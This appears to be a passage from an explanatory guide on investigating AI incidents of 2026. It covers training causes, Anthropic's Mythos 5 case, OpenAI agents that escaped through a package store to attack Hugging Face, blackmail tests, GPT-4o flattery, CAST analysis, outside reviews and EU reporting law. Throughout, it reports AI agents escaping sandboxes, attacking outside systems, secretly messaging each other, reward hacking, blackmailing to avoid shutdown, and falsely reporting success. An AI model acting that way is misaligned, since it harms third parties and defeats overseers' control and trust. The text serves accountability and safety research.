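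METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with broad access to transcripts and staff, but does not appear to have published any findings on them by early December 2026. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only Anthropic's August risk report, so it does not check the September conclusions. Irregular said in July that its own investigation was still under way, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

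The first explanation is still being repeated after its withdrawal. Even in its article about the September assessment, The Next Web said that the environment had accidentally given the model false information "and the model believed it".

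## Tracing the behaviour to training, environment and organisation

Reruns can show that a database's name made a deletion more likely, or that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking after strong hints that its targets were real, but they can't show how the model came to respond that way. To find that out, an investigator has to look at how the developer trained the model, where people deployed it, and who made those choices.

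Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by giving it examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call a task, together with its tools and grader, an environment, and they call each attempt an episode. They also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

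### Four ways to search training for a cause

The bookshop agent's developer had trained it on practice machines where everything with "test" in its name was disposable. An investigator with access to the training records could examine that suspicion in four ways:

| Method | In the bookshop | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints | Run the shop's task on checkpoints from before and after the practice machines | Correlation: the habit appeared during that stretch of training |
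| Search training episodes | Count how often the model deleted things because of their names, and how it scored | Correlation: the model had a chance to learn the habit |
| Retrain with a component removed or added | Repeat the training without the practice machines | Cause, if nothing else differs |
| Estimate the influence of examples | Rank training examples by how far each pushed the model towards the deletion | A prediction about cause, which retraining can test |

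If the deletion rate rises from 10% to 60% between two checkpoints, something that happened in training between them probably raised it. But the developer may have introduced the practice machines and the reward for speed in the same week, in which case comparing the checkpoints can't separate their effects.

A search of the episodes is more informative if it includes the scores. Suppose the model attempts a broken task ten times. Eight honest attempts score 0, and two that break a rule score 1. The average is 0.2, so a typical RL method treats the rule-breaking attempts as 0.8 better than average and the honest ones as 0.2 worse, and it shifts the weights towards breaking the rule. The scores establish what the developer rewarded in this environment, but not whether that training also affected how the model behaves in a bookshop.

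Developers can test whether a training component caused a behaviour by retraining the model without that component. Retraining is expensive, so they often use a smaller model or train two versions from the same checkpoint, one with the component and one without. Two runs can also differ by chance, so comparing one run of each kind may mislead. If two components each produced the behaviour, removing only one may change nothing.

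Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of an example without retraining. Let *g*(*a*) be the list of small changes to the weights that would most increase the probability of the deletion, and *g*(*z*) the list that would most increase the probability of training example *z*. The estimated effect of giving *z* slightly more weight in training is

*g*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

The matrix *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. Leaving *H* aside, if *g*(*a*) is (2, 1) and *g*(*z*) is (1, 0), their dot product is 2, so more of training example *z* would make the deletion more likely. If *g*(*z*) were (−1, 1), the dot product would be −1, and more of that example would make the deletion less likely.

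The estimate takes a lot of computation because these objects are so large. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. Researchers therefore approximate it, but they still have to compute *g*(*z*) for every example they want to rank, which takes about as much computation as training on it once. The estimate also assumes that the other examples would have stayed the same. In RL the model produces its own episodes, so removing an early one could change all the later ones.

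### Where Claude's biased reasoning came from

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic compared checkpoints, searched episodes and retrained a model to find the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

The comparison used 12 scenarios that tempt a model to explain away either a rule or evidence that its target is real. Each model went through each scenario five times, and a grader scored its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, respectively. Opus 5 had averaged about 4.4 early in its RL training, so the bias shrank as that training went on.

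Nearly all the older models had worse scores than Mythos 5, yet it was by far the most willing to do serious harm in the simulated hacking exercise. Either the 12 scenarios don't measure what was unusual about it, or biased reasoning explains only part of its behaviour.

The search of training episodes found mild versions of the behaviour. Graders flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in RL and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. Because the rates did not rise, Anthropic concluded that its environments were probably not rewarding biased reasoning directly. This conclusion is reasonable for the training as a whole, but the overall rate can fall even if a few environments reward the behaviour. Comparing the scores of biased and unbiased attempts at the same task would be a more direct check.

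Anthropic also looked for the excuse from the PyPI incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks whose intended solution didn't work. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, paid with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The model was in fact in a sandbox. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations tend to conclude that they are in one.

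This is a plausible origin for the excuse, but the training rates fit that explanation poorly. In the relevant group of tasks, the behaviour occurred in about 0.14% of Mythos 5's episodes late in training and 0.21% of Opus 5's, yet Opus 5 behaved much better in the replicated incidents.

The retraining experiment gives the clearest causal result. Anthropic builds "alignment environments", for example by making an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. The experiment started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL training, which had an average bias score of about 5.2. The released Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1, while a version that received more alignment environments ended at about 2.8. The environments therefore seem to reduce the bias, but the experiment doesn't show what had produced it by the midway point.

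Anthropic trained two candidates for Mythos 5. The first included early alignment environments, which Anthropic suspected of making the model lazy. The second left them out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment.

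Anthropic's decision to leave out some environments may well have contributed to the behaviour, but no comparison isolates its effect. The two candidates also differed in a penalty for asking questions, which might by itself teach a model to continue when it should check. The later experiment doesn't isolate the effect either, because it added a broader set of environments than the ones Anthropic had left out.

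### What rewarded cheating can do

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. To see where it can lead, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or reviews had identified as hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its reward to get high scores. In the simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while its production models never did.

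So rewarded cheating can produce this kind of attack. But the experiment used a much higher concentration of it than normal training does, so it can't show how much the ordinary amount contributed to any real incident. During a freeze on changes that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. Outsiders can also study the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour, because Golechha, Black and Bloom have released code and some checkpoints for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

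Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which it normally avoids, and traced the error to several misconfigurations. Such training affects how far investigators can trust a chain of thought. They should therefore not rely on a developer's policy alone, but also ask for records of what the training software actually graded.

The model that led the attack on Hugging Face showed the opposite trend to Anthropic's. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both rose over the training runs behind the attack. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

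OpenAI also found episodes in which training rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. A rising rate together with rewarded examples is better evidence of reinforcement than Anthropic had, although OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without those environments.

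Some of the opportunity came from the package store, which the agents later used in their escape. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could already use the store to exchange notes and reach the internet. The model may have learned to use this flaw in its environment, in which case fixing the flaw would not remove the learned behaviour.

### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

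In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Changing the prompt can greatly lower such rates, but it doesn't explain why a model would blackmail anyone.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three explanations for Claude's tendency to blackmail. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded blackmail by accident. Other post-training, such as training in practical skills, might have produced the tendency as a side effect. Or the tendency might have come from pre-training, and later training had failed to override it. They now think the third explanation is largely right. Claude 4's alignment training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so little of it resembled an agent handling a company's email.

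Three experiments support them:

- They ran a small-scale version of post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. According to the shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Had this training rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen.
- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It may have been falling back on what it had read about AIs in general.
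- They took a model that had only gone through pre-training and trained it on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written about blackmail. After the same chat training, it misbehaved less than a model that had not read the stories. With a larger set that included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

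The two models in the story experiment differed only in the text they were trained on before chat training, so the experiment is causal evidence that this kind of text can reduce blackmail. It doesn't show that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To test whether the stories did, Anthropic would have to pre-train a model without them.

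The possibility that the behaviour is a side effect of other training has also been tested only weakly. The small-scale run focused on alignment data, and the later RL runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so neither included much of the training that might have caused the behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Anthropic was less careful in a post on X, where it named the original source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted by Palat in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

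Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting cut it to about 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set in which users faced the dilemmas and the model gave advice. The last step in preparing that set was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19%.

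Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. A zero score alone would not prove that the cause is gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on imitations of the test, but it still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has since described agents that altered records or hid a code change. To judge whether a repair removed the cause, an investigator needs tests that nobody used to design it.

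### The flattering GPT-4o

GPT-4o suddenly began flattering users in April 2025, and the suspected causes were all recent changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

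For example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Each signal's scores are the same in both cases, so someone who checks the signals separately will find nothing wrong.

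OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a retraining experiment. A full test of the three suspected changes would need eight models, one for each combination.

Training explains why the model flattered people, and OpenAI's launch process explains how it reached them. That process had no test for flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The numbers had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on what users liked, and only the testers' concern came from a different source.

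OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and then restored the previous version of the model. The rollback ended the problem without anyone having to know which change had caused it.

### Bugs that look like a worse model

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. It would have been natural to suspect the model, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran it. InfoQ (2025) gives the details:

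| Fault | Who received bad answers |
|---|---|
| A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| A wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 users on August 25–28, Sonnet 4 users from August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug in the step that finds the most likely next tokens | Haiku 3.5 users, for almost two weeks |

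The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints, Anthropic wrote, "didn't point to any single cause". Grouping the complaints by server, model and date would have been more likely to separate the three faults than grouping them by the kind of bad answer, which could have mixed all three together.

Two simple checks should therefore come before any theory about training. The investigator can find out whether the behaviour changed on a date when the weights did not. She can also run the same text through the same weights on different hardware and compare the probabilities for the next token. Small differences are normal, but a large one suggests a fault in the hardware or the software running the model. If a server fault had cut off the end of `orders_test_old` in the bookshop agent's output, retraining the model would have wasted money.

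### Leveson's method for the organisation

Every case so far includes a human decision, such as dropping a set of environments or overruling the testers. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method for examining such decisions, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a failure of control, and asks why the people and devices that should have kept the system within safe limits did not. In outline, the investigator:

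1. Names the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the limits that would have prevented it.
2. Draws the control structure, meaning everyone and everything that could enforce those limits, with the orders each gives and the information each gets back.
3. Works out how each control failed.
4. Reconstructs why each decision seemed reasonable to the person making it, given what they knew, what they were responsible for, and what pressures they were under.
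5. Looks for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as warnings that never reach anyone who can act on them.

Step 4 guards against hindsight. An investigator who writes that a responder "should have realised" something is describing what she knows now. It is more useful to identify what would have had to be different for the responder to realise it at the time.

OpenAI's technical report contains enough facts to begin a CAST analysis, although OpenAI didn't present it as one. The loss was the break-in at Hugging Face. The hazard was an agent acting on outside systems during a test. The safety constraints were that no agent should reach such systems and that somebody should stop any agent that did.

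Early signs appeared from April 20, when an agent wrote an unexpected file to the package store. On May 12, during training, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began to reply. By May 26, agents were using the store to reach the internet.

| Control | How it failed | Why it may have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Agents could reach the package store, and through it the internet | They needed software, and an internal store was safer than direct access |
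| Monitoring of the chain of thought | It concentrated on internal coding agents and did not cover these evaluations | Coding agents touch real company code, while tests run in a sandbox |
| An internal team, late May | It saw the message board and forbidden internet access, and the activity continued | It may have looked like an oddity of one experiment |
| On-call staff, June 27 | They traced a scan of the network to a hacking test and advised that the run need not stop | A hacking test is supposed to produce scans |
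| Incident responders, July 5–7 | After agents' heavy use brought down the store, they repaired it, and testing resumed | They had found the holes and closed them |

Only the first reason comes from OpenAI. The rest are guesses that interviews would have to confirm. An interviewer would want to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month, whether they had the authority to stop a run, and what they stood to lose by stopping one.

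The July restart needs the most explanation. By then responders had found an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands, and they knew someone had gained administrator control of the store. That was much stronger evidence than a network scan. They removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the store's developer. OpenAI says they also preserved the old store's data, so some of the June messages that Wijk and colleagues described as erased may survive.

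Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight (UTC) on July 8. The responders had treated the earlier event as a software flaw. They fixed that flaw, but the agents still had the same unsolvable tasks, the same persistence and a store they could write to.

In June, staff had established that agents were using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in July were unaware of the board and its significance. Under CAST, this would count as missing feedback in the control structure. The missing feedback matters more than whether one person on call made a poor decision, because the next person would have lacked the same information.

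OpenAI's remedies partly address this. Its monitors now cover training and evaluations and alert staff around the clock. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued unless someone argued for stopping it. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the people who designed the monitoring already knew about that attack.

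OpenAI limits its report to technical lessons and is reviewing its response process separately. For now, the public account is much clearer about what each group did than about why.

### Does blaming the environment excuse the model?

A well-behaved agent would have stopped at an impossible task whatever the network allowed, so broken tasks, open connections and missed alerts do not excuse the model's behaviour. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, but it also says that Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

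Experiments can test separately how the model and its surroundings affect behaviour. Anthropic put different models in the same copy of the Hugging Face attack, and only the one that had trained on hackable environments attacked, so the model makes a difference. The surroundings do too. OpenAI kept the task the same and found that using the system prompt and software from its coding product could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its usual level. The tasks also seem to matter. Among the benchmark's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, though this is only a correlation.

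The opposite mistake is to blame the model and excuse the company. Anthropic wrote in August that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they happened in a partner's environment. In the same post, it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". CAST treats supervising a partner as one of the company's own controls, so Anthropic's denial is true only in a narrow sense.

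OpenAI similarly attributes its incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The particular combination may have been rare, but someone with all the earlier records would have had less reason to be surprised. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI's own review found that probing and cheating had been rising during training.

Dividing the blame into percentages doesn't help. Suppose a reckless model attacks in 40% of runs in a leaky environment, a careful model attacks in 1%, and neither attacks in a sealed environment. Replacing the reckless model with the careful one would prevent nearly all the attacks, and sealing the environment would prevent all of them, so their shares of the blame would add up to almost 200%. An investigator can instead report how changing each factor affects the attack rate, and who can change it. In the bookshop, the owner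 controls the agent's permissions and the developer controls its training. If the report names only one of these factors, whoever controls the other has no reason to act.

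## Stating the findings and letting others check them

In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agents had carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and that their goal was to steal test solutions. The count came from Hugging Face's forensic analysis. A month later, Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. Their conclusion revised the reported motive but left the count unchanged. The article had stated both with the same confidence, so readers couldn't tell that the motive was much less certain than the count.

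### Five kinds of claim

An investigator can prevent this by making clear what kind of claim each sentence makes. The five kinds below are a working arrangement, not an official scale. The figures come from the bookshop example and are invented.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is on record | "The agent deleted `orders_test` at 14:02" | A log the agent could not edit, preferably checked against a second one | "The agent sabotaged the shop" |
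| The model gave this reason | "Before the deletion, it wrote that nothing had used the database for months" | The raw text, and proof that it came before the action | "It deleted the database because it thought nobody used it" |
| Changing this factor changes the rate | "Under a neutral name, deletions fell from 60% to 45% of reruns" | Many runs of the same model that differ only in this factor | "The name caused the loss of these orders" |
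| This internal mechanism took part | "Removing the model's representation of 'in use' raised deletions from 60% to 80%" | A change to the activations, compared with a random change of the same size | "The model knew that the database was live" |
| This part of training produced the tendency | "Versions trained without the practice machines delete the database in 10% of reruns" | Retraining with only that part changed, preferably more than once | "The practice machines explain this deletion" |

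The rows are not ranked by reliability. A rate measured over thousands of runs can be more reliable than a single log entry, and even simple facts can be wrong. Anthropic corrected two in its September assessment the day after publishing it. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

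More evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish another kind. Ten thousand reruns would measure the effect of the database's name very precisely, but they wouldn't show which part of training made the model sensitive to names.

It also helps to keep the strength of the evidence separate from the seriousness of the behaviour. Anthropic's summary table rates how worrying each behaviour was on a colour scale from green to red. Mythos 5 got an orange cell for signs that its statements might not match its internal state, and only the words "weakly suggests" show that the evidence was thin. A reader who skims the colours could assume the orange finding is as well supported as the red ones. A second column for confidence would prevent that misreading.

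Readers also need to know which data a finding comes from. Wijk and colleagues disclose that some of their results come from experiments on their earlier, smaller set of transcripts, and that they could not repeat those experiments on the full set. Those are the results to recheck first if anyone gets access to the data again.

### Rewriting "the agent panicked and lied"

Suppose the bookshop run had ended differently. After deleting the database, the agent opens the shop's order page and gets an error. Within 40 seconds, it sends three commands to restore the database, and all of them fail. It then tells the owner, "Done. All live data is intact." A technician writes in the incident report that the agent panicked and lied.

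Three failed commands in 40 seconds may be normal for this agent, though that pace would look frantic in a person. The technician would have to compare it with the agent's usual pace, and even an unusual burst would not establish anything like fear. "Lied" combines three claims: that the message was false, that the model represented it as false, and that it wrote the message to mislead the owner. The record supports only the first.

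An investigator can test part of the rest by rerunning the model 100 times from just before the final message, and another 100 times with the error and the failed commands removed. The claim that all live data is intact appears in 34 of the first 100 runs and 31 of the second. The difference of 3 percentage points is well within the margin of error of about 13, so she has found no sign that the error and failed commands prompted the claim. This makes a habit of reassuring people a more plausible explanation than a cover-up, but it doesn't rule out a cover-up, because the model could produce the same sentence for different reasons in the two conditions.

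Her version of the finding might read:

- **Supported:** The agent deleted a database that contained the current orders. It then received an error from the order page, tried three times to restore the database, failed, and told the owner that all live data was intact. This was false. In its reasoning, it had put the error down to a slow cache. In reruns, it made the same claim about as often when it had seen no error.
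- **Possible explanations:** The model mistook the error for a cache problem. It tends to end tasks with a reassuring message, whatever has happened. It registered the loss and concealed it.
- **Unknown:** Whether the model represented the orders as lost when it wrote the message, since nobody has examined its activations. Whether its training rewarded reassuring reports.

This version is longer than the technician's but more useful to the people who have to act on it. The owner gets a false report whichever of the three explanations is right, so she can install a program that checks the databases before any success message reaches her. The developer has more reason to find out which explanation is right, because training a model to read error messages better won't stop it from concealing them.

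### Testing a remedy on new cases

A proposed remedy is also a causal claim, since it predicts that the behaviour will become rarer. The obvious test is to replay the original incident, but a model can pass that test by learning the incident itself. Suppose the developer retrains the bookshop model on examples of wrongly deleted databases and runs four tests, each 100 times before and 100 times after:

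| Test | Deletions before | Deletions after |
|---|---|---|
| `orders_test`, a database in daily use | 60 | 0 |
| `tmp_invoices`, a folder in daily use | 40 | 35 |
| `scratch2`, a cloud disk in daily use | 44 | 41 |
| `old_demo`, an idle database that the owner asked the agent to delete | 95 | 50 |

The remedy may only have taught the model to leave databases alone. It looks perfect on the original case, but the drops for the folder and the cloud disk are well within the margin of error. The result for `old_demo` supports this explanation and also shows a drawback of the remedy, since the agent now fails to do a legitimate job half the time. A good set of tests therefore includes cases that share the suspected cause but look different, and cases where the agent should go ahead.

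Anthropic's replays show how testing a model on only one transcript can mislead. When Claude Opus 5 took over Mythos 5's transcript just before the decision to upload the malicious package, it held back every time, compared with about 23% of the time for Mythos 5. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, holding back about 85% of the time on the first transcript and 75% on the second. These replays covered a single turn and started from another model's work, so they are weak evidence about what either model would do in a run of its own.

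Held-out tests, which the developer does not use in training, give better evidence. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it is unlikely to have trained its newer models to do well on its 12 scenarios for the problem. The newer models' better scores on those scenarios probably reflect a more general change.

But the choice of scenarios may exaggerate the improvement. The scenarios Anthropic built had already drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other production models. Suppose two equally biased models each fail a random half of possible scenarios, and a tester keeps only those that the older model fails. The older model will then fail every remaining scenario and the newer one only half of them, although neither is better. To avoid this, the tester can finalize the list of scenarios before running any model on them.

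Anthropic has made its three simulated replications, including the broken hacking exercise, a standard part of testing before release, which will help it notice if the behaviour returns. But held-out tests gradually become less informative about unfamiliar situations if staff keep adjusting models until they pass. Some of the tests should therefore come from people outside the training team, who keep them private.

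An improvement that carries over to a different kind of work is encouraging. Anthropic's sandbox tests used ordinary software engineering, data work and server administration instead of hacking. Mythos 5 tried to escape in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Even so, a remedy for a rare behaviour is hard to confirm. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs of each version, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

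Remedies outside the model need to be tested on new cases too. Outsiders can supply these for a monitor by trying to get past it. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

### What outside investigators need

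In a July 2026 post on investigating AI propensities after incidents, METR argues that independent researchers should lead investigations of the most serious cases, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants these researchers to ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

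Researchers need several kinds of access to answer these questions. Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct them, can support claims about actions and stated reasons. To measure rates, they have to run every model involved. For claims about training, METR wants researchers to be able to search the training data with AI classifiers and, for a deeper study, to have parts of the data removed and the effects measured. They would also interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower initial investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

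The two investigations that METR has since agreed to differ a great deal from each other:

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Scope | The behaviour and its origins | Seven agreed questions, origins excluded | All four incidents |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, mostly from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the incident dates |
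| Running the models | All those involved | Not the main one | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Staff | Interviews | Long conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Data searches and retraining | Excluded | Not mentioned in the announcement |

At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could ask which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked the researchers to add a seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a good question because so many of the tasks were impossible. It was also the only one of the seven about a possible cause outside the model, while the agreement did not allow the researchers to ask how training had produced the behaviour.

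The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could make well-supported claims about what the agents did and wrote, but because they could not rerun the main model, they could not measure what would have changed its behaviour.

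Anthropic's terms are broader. The company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, although the formal agreement requires both sides to consent to an extension. Access to other transcripts lets METR look for signs of the behaviour well before the incidents, whereas the OpenAI agreement went back only to June 26 and excluded earlier incidents from training. Anthropic's announced terms don't settle whether METR can run the models itself or who has the final say over what it publishes.

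### Is an investigation by invitation independent?

Critics of the OpenAI engagement say it was not meaningfully independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could veto the questions, and had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people next time, which gives them a reason to be gentle. The company still gets credit for inviting outsiders. Some critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to investigate aviation accidents and doesn't depend on an airline's goodwill.

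Wijk and colleagues write that they don't want to discourage companies from voluntarily sharing information about misaligned models, and that a harsh experience might lead developers to keep outsiders away from future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Several features of the arrangement limited OpenAI's control. METR took no payment except free API credits. OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The investigators also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If they and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important deletion, they would have had to disclose the deletion in that statement. When the investigators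 complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to hide something.

These safeguards make the published findings less likely to be false. But the critics are right that safeguards can't make up for questions nobody was allowed to ask. A report can answer all seven questions accurately and still not tell the public whether training produced the behaviour, which is the question that matters most for the next model.

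METR's reply is persuasive as long as access is voluntary. Without outside investigators, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the agents' reasoning. But the reply also confirms that dependence on the company influenced how the investigators wrote. A legal right to investigate the most serious incidents would remove the dilemma, because a developer could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by refusing access the next time.

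### What the law requires about causes

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The article doesn't mention causes, but the EU's code of practice does. Following the code is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance.

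According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the code calls for a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is more specific than asking only for a root cause, but it doesn't explain how to establish that a factor contributed. A provider could probably comply by describing a bad prompt and a missing safeguard, without examining the model's training.

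The first report is due within a fixed time:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

This report doesn't have to include the root cause analysis, which is due in the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The provider also sends updates every four weeks. Reporting the facts before the causes makes sense, given that Anthropic later withdrew its July explanation, which it blames partly on wanting to disclose quickly. Its revised account took another 41 days and still did not identify a single root cause. A provider facing a deadline may be tempted to name one anyway, so regulators should accept "not established" as an answer if the provider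 lists what it tested.

The code should also help investigators by requiring providers to keep their documentation for at least five years and to report patterns that may be connected to the incident, including near misses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that providers must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report problems. Without such a channel, a developer might never hear about harm on a customer's computer.

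Article 73 of the AI Act applies instead to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that they normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed. *Article 73*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, then requires them to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an AI agent, that could mean saving the old weights and scaffolding before installing a fix.

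Amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for classifying and governing high-risk systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The timeline does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, and the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The bookshop's agent would probably not count as high-risk even then, so its owner could not rely on Article 73 to make anyone investigate.

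The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in how the United States responds to AI risk. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, describes lawmakers as struggling with serious incidents that happen during testing or training and pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face and the upload to PyPI both began as tests. A law that applies only once a model is on sale, or only when a catastrophe is close, would not require anyone to explain either one.
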